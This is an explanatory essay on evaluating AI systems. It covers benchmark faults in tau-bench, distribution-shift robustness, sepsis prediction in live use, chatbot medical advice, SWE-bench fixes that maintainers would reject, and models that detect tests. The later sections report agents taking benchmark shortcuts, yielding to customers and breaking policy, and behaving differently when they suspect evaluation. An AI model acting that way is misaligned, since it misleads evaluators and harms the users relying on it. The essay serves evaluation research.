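On SciCode, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents solved at least part of the task in 50.2% of the runs in which they wrote and passed a test of their own, and in 26.9% of the others, a risk ratio of 1.87. This doesn't prove that writing tests helped, because an easier task makes an agent more likely both to pass its own test and to solve part of the problem. With enough data, a statistical analysis can adjust for differences between tasks and models, but Kirgis and colleagues advise against any causal claim without an experiment.

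### Faults in half of an airline benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues then applied the principles to the airline part of tau-bench, using logs from 13 models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They first looked for tasks that agents almost never completed and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. The second pattern is suspicious because better agents should not usually do worse on a sound task. They used these logs to build a rubric for identifying failures caused by the benchmark. A failure qualified if the agent had followed the written policy and reasonably met the customer's request, and if a problem in the task best explained the failure. Two language models applied the rubric, and the researchers then checked every task by hand.

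They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions, such as a customer who doesn't want to "waste" a certificate, without any definition of waste. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price. (An Amazon team had independently flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among these 25.)

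Removing the 25 faulty tasks from the set of 50 raised the average pass^5 (success on all five attempts) from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents had passed almost none of the faulty tasks consistently, so the removal halved the number of tasks but barely changed the average number consistently passed, from 10.4 to 10. The new figure is a much better estimate of what the agents could do, but it may be slightly too high because the rubric examined only failed runs and so could not find tasks whose faulty answer key accepted bad work.

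Better benchmark design reduces how much of the logs evaluators need to read, but they can't know that a design is good until they have read some. A repaired task stays repaired, and a later version of tau-bench already fixes several known problems. But somebody had to find those problems first, in a benchmark that many teams had already used. Kirgis and colleagues also expect agents to keep finding shortcuts that no designer foresaw, and more capable agents to find more of them.

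Reading logs also takes less computation than producing them. A language model that searches a log goes through it only a few times, whereas the agent had to process its growing record at every step. A bigger obstacle than computation is that outsiders often don't have the logs. Developers may withhold them because they worry about privacy, trade secrets or test questions leaking into training data. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details, giving independent evaluators controlled access, and creating a public register of each benchmark's known faults.

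### Taking one failure from a number to a cause and back

Most evaluators who read logs also use metrics, and the two work best when evaluators alternate between them. They use a metric to choose which logs to read, and reading those logs suggests a cause for the result. They then write a rubric or test for that cause and count how often it occurs.

A failure from the same airline benchmark can illustrate the cycle. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, so a company that looked only at this number would have considered them equally good. But real customers argue, and the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy in only 13 of the 25 sound tasks. An evaluator would therefore start with the result on those 13 tasks and read the logs in which a customer received something the policy forbids.

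A reader of such logs has to separate agents that gave in from agents that made an ordinary mistake. Kirgis and colleagues' rubric counts a case only if all of these are true:

- A clear policy forbids what the customer wants, given the facts.
- The customer asks for an exception, gives reasons to bend the rule or repeats the request after a refusal.
- The agent then does what the customer asked, or promises to, against the policy.

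An agent that mistakenly cancels a ticket before the customer has argued has broken the policy, but it doesn't count as persuaded. When a language model applied this rubric to the conversations, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in. This is a rough estimate, because both models are old, the customers were simulated and there were only 13 tasks. The difference is still large enough that the company should test its own candidates for this fault before choosing one.

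An airline could also test whether customers' arguing causes its agent to pay improper refunds. Suppose it writes 200 requests for refunds that its policy forbids and runs each one twice, once with a customer who accepts a refusal and once with a customer who keeps pushing. If the agent wrongly grants 6 requests in the first case and 30 in the second, pressure raises the rate of improper refunds from 3% to 15%. The airline might then add a separate program that checks every refund against the policy, and repeat the test. It would also have to count the customers who deserve a refund but no longer get one. Even if improper refunds fall to zero, someone should read new conversations, because the agent may have started to hand out travel vouchers, which the program doesn't check.

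## Does higher average accuracy bring robustness?

Repeating such checks after every repair takes a lot of work, much of which would be unnecessary if more accurate models were also more robust. People who trust held-out accuracy expect that they largely are, because in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy usually rise together, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". People who hold the other views don't think developers can count on this. The most detailed evidence on both sides comes from classifiers, which researchers can train by the thousand.

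### Fifty copies of one network

In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, then a standard image network, 50 times on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The altered images are from ImageNet-C at its highest severity.

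| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied settings and positions) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Because of underspecification, two copies of ResNet-50 could have almost the same ImageNet score, but one might by chance get 25% of the pixelated images right and the other 15%.

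A forecaster who checks only the fit to early data may have no reason to prefer one epidemic forecast over another, even when the two predict very different peaks. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone can still catch the disease, and infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10, but also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. In the standard model of epidemics, 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

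Underspecification differs from a failure caused by a spurious correlation. If the skin-lesion classifier needed the surgical ink for its best held-out score, every well-trained copy would depend on it, and removing that dependence would lower the score. With underspecification, some copies may already behave well, and a developer can find them with a stress test without lowering held-out accuracy. Retraining helps tell the two problems apart, because copies that fail to very different degrees point to underspecification. Underspecification explains only a small part of the accuracy lost on pixelated images, since all 50 copies lost roughly 45 points or more and choosing the best one would have recovered only about five.

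Small differences between copies of a model can still matter in medicine. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test that allowed for this suggested that the result was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar types of camera but clearly different calibration on the new one, so a clinic with the new camera could not have used their calibration on the familiar ones to choose between them.

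These results don't refute accuracy on the line. The copies' ImageNet scores were too close together to predict much, and their correlations with accuracy on corrupted images were indistinguishable from zero. Of the two networks, BiT was more accurate on ImageNet and far more accurate on every other test, which is the usual pattern. *CNS-Bench* (2025) gives newer evidence for the first view. Larger image models lost less accuracy under shift, but in one family of models their higher ID accuracy explained the whole advantage. At equal ID accuracy, the larger models did slightly worse on shifted images (a partial correlation of −0.36 between size and OOD accuracy).

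### Real data on which the trend reverses

A reversal of the usual trend would be a more serious problem for the first view. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that learns to recognise cows by grass and camels by sand. Suppose Model A uses only the animal and classifies 88% of pictures correctly, whatever the background. Model B also uses the background, and is right on 97% of pictures with the usual background and 30% of the rest. If 95% of the ID pictures have the usual background, B scores 93.7% on them, higher than A. If only half of the new pictures do, B scores 63.5%, well below A's 88%.

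Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for this pattern in classifiers that find tumours in tissue slides. They took ten pre-trained networks that differed only in their seed and retrained the last layer of each with ten further seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They also trained sets of 24 classifiers together, penalising any two that relied on the same features, so that the sets would cover a wider range of behaviour.

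Among classifiers built on the same pre-trained network, those with higher ID accuracy usually had lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences were small with ordinary training, but the pattern was obvious among the more varied classifiers. Their OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, perhaps because the later gains came from learning features specific to the original hospitals.

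The choice of models can hide such a pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the falling trend disappeared. The points formed a nearly vertical line, with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had earlier found such a line and reported no trade-off. In some studies, researchers also discard every model whose held-out score is below the best before they test on shifted data, so they cannot find out whether a discarded model would have done better.

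Teney and colleagues report inverse patterns on four of five further datasets, but these vary widely in strength. The trade-off was clear when classifiers sorted research abstracts from a later period by subject. It was also clear for photographs of birds, but the creators of that dataset had deliberately reversed the backgrounds. For toxic comments, it was strong with one training method and minimal with another. For old yearbook portraits, ID and OOD accuracy mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models. On hospital readmissions, the correlation was mostly positive. Teney and colleagues say they set out to prove that inverse cases exist, not that they are common, and their evidence supports that claim.

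More photographs with the same backgrounds would not fix Model B, but different data might. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, using a mixture of ordinary questions and misleading ones, where a spurious correlation suggests the wrong answer. As the share of misleading questions rose, the models got better at misleading questions of types they had not seen in training, but worse at ordinary ones. Part of that loss may have come from training on fewer ordinary questions. A trade-off is not inevitable. On the tissue slides, the best published methods use knowledge about the task, and they exceed both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in Teney and colleagues' experiment.

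### How OODSelect finds a reversed subset

Teney and colleagues found reversals of the usual trend by varying the models. Salaudeen and colleagues instead varied the test data, using a method called OODSelect to look for a part of an OOD test set on which the trend reverses.

1. Train N models on the ID data and measure each model's held-out accuracy, aᵢ.
2. Run every model on all d of the OOD examples. Record the results in a matrix Z, where Zᵢⱼ is 1 if model i is right on example j and 0 if it is wrong.
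3. Represent a choice of S examples by a list s, where sⱼ is 1 if example j is included and 0 if not. The accuracy of model i on the chosen examples is then bᵢ(s) = (1/S) Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ sⱼ.
4. Find the list that makes the correlation between the two accuracies as low as possible:

minimise corr( Φ⁻¹(a), Φ⁻¹(b(s)) ) subject to Σⱼ sⱼ = S

Φ⁻¹ is the same probit transform that researchers use to draw the line relating in-distribution (ID) accuracy to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so the algorithm lets each sⱼ take any value from 0 to 1 and adjusts all of them gradually, with a penalty of λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)² if their total differs from S.

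Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 images from another institution. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 on all the images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. A more detailed list of results in the same paper gives the second correlation as −0.46, with a standard error of 0.14, so its exact size is uncertain.

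The researchers call a trend reversed if the correlation is −0.3 or lower. The table uses the detailed list and gives the largest subset with a reversed trend for each dataset. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation on that subset, which is much less sensitive to a few unusual models.

| Test data | Examples | Correlation on all | Reversed subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
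|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, one new hospital | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue slides, another new hospital | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Wildlife at a new camera site | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
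| Sketches of familiar objects | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not drive the trends. This conclusion holds for the chest X-rays, but the rank correlation is positive for the sketches and for one of the hospitals, where models with higher in-distribution accuracy still tended to rank higher.

### What the controls rule out

An algorithm built to find a reversed trend will often find one, so the negative correlations need strong controls.

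Luck is one possible explanation, since the better models will fail on some of the thousands of images by chance, and the algorithm could select those images. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to choose the images, 20% to tune the method and the last 20% to measure the correlation. Accidental failures would not recur in models that were not used to choose the images. In another check, where the models in the final test also had different architectures from those used for the selection, the correlation on chest X-rays became weaker but stayed negative.

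Random subsets of the same size kept the positive trend, with a correlation of 0.84 for 55,000 chest X-rays. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal either. On the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was usually near zero. It was −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays, compared with −0.98 for the 7,500 that OODSelect chose.

Wrong labels are harder to exclude. A better model is more likely to contradict a wrong label and lose a point for it, which would reverse the trend without any spurious correlation. The check on difficult images catches labels that nearly every model contradicts, but not those that only some models contradict. General-purpose vision-language models, which the researchers tested without training them on the ID data, provide some evidence against this explanation. Their accuracy on the selected images rose with their ID accuracy (a correlation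 of 0.94 for chest X-rays). If wrong labels were the main cause, the better general-purpose models should have lost points too. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that these models are robust, because they may have seen the images before, or the ID images and the selected images may have been equally new to them.

The controls also leave open whether the result holds for new patients, because the final test used new models but the same images. A subset is only a list of images, so a hospital can't tell whether its next patient belongs to it. Salaudeen and colleagues say that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. But their evidence is mainly that one category of these conditions appeared in 68% of the subset's images, compared with 61% of all the images. Scoring the models on every patient with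 a pleural condition would test the claim more directly.

The size of a reversed subset can also be misleading. Suppose Model C has higher ID accuracy than Model D but gets fewer images right in a subset of a 1,000-image test. Adding images that every model gets right would enlarge the subset, but Model D would still be more accurate on it.

| Images | Number | C gets right | D gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
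| Easy for both | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| C does better | 250 | 225 | 150 |
| D does better | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 885 | 840 |

The easy images and those on which D does better make up 75% of the test. On this subset, D's accuracy is 92% and C's is 88%, even though D does better on only 15% of the images. Salaudeen and colleagues' 55,000 chest X-rays may likewise include many on which nearly all the models agree, so the subset's size is a poor estimate of how many patients would be better off with a less accurate model.

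### Whether the best model becomes the worst

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), an article from MIT's news office, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This range matches the sizes of the reversed subsets, from the sketches to the chest X-rays.

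This claim is stronger than the correlations for those subsets support. A correlation of −0.60 means that ID accuracy accounts for only 36% of the variation in accuracy on the subset. If 100 models' accuracies followed bell curves with this correlation, the model with the highest ID accuracy would be the worst on the subset only about one time in seven. For the sketches, where the correlation is −0.30, this would happen even less often.

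The claim is much closer to the truth for smaller subsets. On 30,000 of the chest X-rays (42%), the correlation was −0.99, so the models' order was almost exactly reversed, even though the overall trend on the test set was strongly positive. But this correlation still uses average accuracy over the subset, and the best model overall could be right about most of the patients in it.

### Benchmarks that cannot show the problem

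Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, go further and argue that many standard benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether models rely on spurious correlations. The cows and camels example illustrates their reasoning. Model B is more accurate than Model A as long as at least 87% of the new pictures have the usual background. A benchmark on which 90% do would therefore rank B first, and higher ID accuracy would go with higher OOD accuracy. A researcher might conclude that relying on backgrounds does no harm, when the benchmark contained too few unusual backgrounds to reveal the harm.

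A benchmark can reveal the fault only if it makes the misleading pattern much weaker or reverses it. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives such a condition for non-causal correlations. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They audited leading OOD datasets, found that most still showed accuracy on the line, and recommend looking for events that changed the data naturally, such as a pandemic.

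The argument is convincing for someone who wants to know whether a model depends on backgrounds or chest drains, but it doesn't apply to every use of a benchmark. A buyer usually wants to know how well a model will do on the data it is likely to be used on. If most of those data have the usual backgrounds, a benchmark with the usual backgrounds is the right one, and B is the better purchase. The argument also risks being circular, because researchers who discard every benchmark that shows accuracy on the line can't use the remaining ones to estimate how often ID accuracy is a good guide.

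### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

A robust model should also detect inputs unlike anything it was trained to classify. A classifier trained to recognize only cows and camels can't label a picture of a bicycle correctly, so a detector should reject the picture. Many detectors compute a score from a trained model's outputs or internal activations and reject inputs that score below a threshold.

Researchers have often assumed that more accurate classifiers make unfamiliar images easier to detect. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested this with 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. They evaluated each version with 21 detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a familiar image higher than an unfamiliar one.

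Models detected unfamiliar images better as their accuracy rose to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 (a rank correlation of 0.38). Above that level, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose (−0.08). Many of the less accurate models were adversarially trained, so the initial improvement partly reflects that one method. Krumpl and colleagues link the later decline to training techniques such as blending two images into one. These raise accuracy but narrow the range of the model's scores, so the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

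A correlation of −0.08 is too weak to justify choosing a less accurate model. The more useful finding is that extra accuracy stopped improving detection. The decline was pronounced for some detectors, negligible for others and absent for one. A developer who switches to a more accurate classifier should therefore retest the detector with it.

### Where both sides can be right

Much of the disagreement disappears once both sides specify which models and data they are comparing. A model can be better on average and worse for a subgroup, as Model C was. Average accuracy is a good starting point for choosing one model for a whole hospital, but someone responsible for patients with one condition needs the score for those patients. The chest X-ray results are a good reason not to infer that score from the average.

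How well ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy also depends on whether the models come from different training methods or the same one. Replacing ResNet-50 with BiT raised both accuracies. Among copies of ResNet-50, ID accuracy barely predicted OOD accuracy, and among Teney and colleagues' tissue classifiers from one network, higher ID accuracy often went with lower OOD accuracy. Held-out accuracy is therefore a sensible way to choose between a weak method and a strong one, but a poor way to choose among the last few versions of the strong one, which may differ by a tenth of a point.

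A developer can act on both findings with little extra effort. During training, she can save versions at several stages instead of keeping only the one with the highest held-out score. She can then compare the saved versions on a labelled sample from the setting where the model will be used, and measure the accuracy of the best one on a fresh sample.

### An experiment that could decide more

The two sides still disagree about whether robustness is a lasting quality that developers can select for, separate from accuracy. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* uses a measure that bears on this, the partial correlation between two OOD scores. For two new hospitals it would be

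partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the models' accuracies at the two hospitals, and r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each with ID accuracy. Suppose r₁ and r₂ are both 0.85. If r₁₂ is 0.72, the partial correlation is about zero, so a model that does unexpectedly well at one hospital is no more likely to do so at the other. If r₁₂ is 0.80, it is 0.28, which suggests that the models share some robustness that their ID accuracy doesn't capture.

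In a good experiment, researchers would train models by several methods, save versions throughout training and keep even those with low held-out scores. Before testing, they would define subgroups that a hospital can recognise, such as patients with pleural conditions or patients with a collapsed lung but no chest drain. They would then score every version on new patients at two hospitals.

If the first view is right, versions with higher ID accuracy should do at least as well in nearly every subgroup, and the partial correlation should be close to zero. If versions with higher ID accuracy tend to do worse in the same subgroup at both hospitals, developers will have to work on robustness for those patients separately. The hospitals should use different scanners and draw on different populations. Otherwise, models might do well at both only because they suit one brand of scanner.

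## Do test results carry over to actual use?

An experiment at two hospitals would show how often each model is right about new patients, but not what happens when busy doctors and nurses have to act on its answers. Anyone who relies on tests assumes that the results carry over to actual use, at least in part. To check this, a study has to measure the same system, or a similar one, both in tests and in use.

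### The original Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment can save lives, but doctors often struggle to recognise sepsis in time. In 2018 Epic, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC here is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without.

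In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63. The table counts these stays, treating a score of 6 or higher as an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
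| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors would often have learned nothing new even from a correct alert, because only 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had not received antibiotics in time. There was one such patient for every 38 alerts.

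Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined a correct prediction. Its developers counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. It could therefore do well on Epic's test by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, much as the skin-lesion classifier relied on surgical ink. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers suspected something similar. The 2021 team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

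### A test figure that held up

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Epic released version 2 in August 2022. The new model uses a different algorithm and Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also fine-tune it on data from their own past patients. In Epic's tests at three sites, its AUC was between 0.83 and 0.86.

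*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) then evaluated version 2 in live use over 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. All four had fine-tuned the model beforehand.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
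| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's figure predicted these results well. At two of the health systems, the AUC was about what Epic had reported, and at the other two it was higher. The original model, which ran in the background on the same patients, did worse at every site, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. This is strong evidence because outside researchers collected it while staff were using the model.

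The true performance may have been a little lower, for two reasons. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order them. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after version 2 arrived, which is reassuring. They also had to leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available.

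The agreement is also partly due to the shared definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained sepsis model on 198,494 patient visits. Its performance varied substantially between three common definitions and was best with Sepsis-3. A hospital that judges its care by another definition will probably get a different result.

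The alert threshold did not carry over between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14, while Emory could set it at 37. A model with a good AUC can also raise many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an even larger contrast at three hospitals near Boston, which ran version 2 without fine-tuning and without showing staff its alerts. The model had an AUC of 0.86, in line with Epic's figure, when scored once per stay, as is usual. This method takes a sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. When the researchers instead scored the model every hour on whether sepsis followed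 within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. The hourly result is closer to what a nurse receiving the alerts would experience.

Even a model that ranks patients poorly can help them. MetroHealth, the Cleveland hospital system in the table, ran a randomised comparison in its emergency department and published it before Epic released version 2. Patients whose care staff could see Epic's alerts got antibiotics sooner and had more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. The result comes from one hospital, but it shows that the benefit also depends on who receives an alert and what they do next.

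### People with a chatbot and the chatbot alone

A chatbot relies on what its user types, unlike a sepsis model, which takes its inputs from the patient's record. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant received one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

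Three groups of participants each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table gives the results in per cent.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
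| Model mentions one in a conversation | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Model alone chooses the best action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Participant chooses the best action | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

People with a chatbot chose the best action no more often than the control group did. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

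To find out why, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

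Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were right. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were right, so participants did little better than by picking from the suggestions at random.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these problems. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, a model could score above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of participants succeeded. Bean, Payne and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they struggled with different scenarios than people did.

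The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants. One relevant condition was enough to count as a success, so a model that gave a long list had an advantage over a person who named one or two. Participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully. But the control group worked under the same conditions, so these points don't explain why the chatbots failed to help.

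The trial took place between August and October 2024, so the models are now old. A newer chatbot that asks good follow-up questions might avoid much of the first problem, missing information. Finding out would require testing it with people, because the exam scores were already high in 2024.

### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a more direct comparison, because maintainers, who decide whether to accept a fix, can review the same code that a benchmark has scored. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (Whitfill et al., 2026) reports such a comparison for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 fixes written by five AI models, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. All but 31 of the fixes had passed the benchmark's automatic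 tests.

As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted, and approved 68% of them. The researchers divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval got an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' benchmark scores were 35 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers before this adjustment, and 24 points higher after it.

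METR did not include the uncertainty in the human baseline. With only 47 fixes, the interval around 68% is about plus or minus 13 points. If the true rate were 55%, the average gap would shrink to about 16 points, so the main conclusion would still hold. The evidence that the gap was growing over time was weak.

Some of the rejected fixes broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem, which are worse faults than poor style. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, and better instructions might remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the gap may be different for current models.

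Automatic tests can also reject correct fixes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a project's tests may be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. This seemed rare in the SWE-bench study. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed fixes for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one problem.

### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often infer that they may be in a test, so their behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI has found that its models get better at detecting tests with each generation, because stronger models more easily detect made-up data or inconsistent responses from tools.

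Models can behave worse when they suspect a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae. The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57% to 84% of the test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of the real cases.

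The purpose a model attributed to the test mattered more. When it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it inferred that it was supposed to resist malicious instructions, it succeeded only 23% of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen checked this with an experiment in which telling agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose substantially raised or lowered their success rate. The real cases matched the test only roughly, so part of the gap may have other causes.

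Models can also behave better when they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. After peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This is a tentative result from a single task. It fits the OpenAI experiment, since the added line told the model both that the task was part of a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. Because testing can make behaviour better or worse, evaluators can't correct for the effect by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

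### Four causes and what can detect them

The gaps between test and use have four main causes, and a single system can suffer from several at once.

- **Different data.** In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests the new mix of patients as a possible reason.
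- **Different users.** Members of the public left out symptoms that the written scenarios included. Nurses in the Thai clinics similarly took photographs in poor light that the eye-disease classifier rejected.
- **A narrower definition of success.** Epic's original test rewarded predictions that came too late to help, and SWE-bench accepts code that maintainers would turn down.
- **Behaviour that changes under test.** An agent may act on its guess about what the evaluator wants.

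Contamination and cheating can widen a gap further, because they raise the test score without making the system more useful.

| Evaluation | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Held-out test | None of the four causes, if the test data come from the same source as the training data |
| Tests on subgroups and shifted data | Different data, if somebody foresaw the change |
| Case-by-case tests | Some differences between users, such as wording; changed behaviour, if testers vary what they tell the model about the test |
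| Repeated trials and monitoring | Different data and users once the system is in use; changed behaviour, if someone compares the records with test results |
| An argument for what the score measures | A narrow definition of success, often before any new data arrive |
| Reading and observation | Different users and a narrow definition; changed behaviour, if the model writes down its suspicion |
| A trial in use | The combined effect of all four, for the outcomes it measures |

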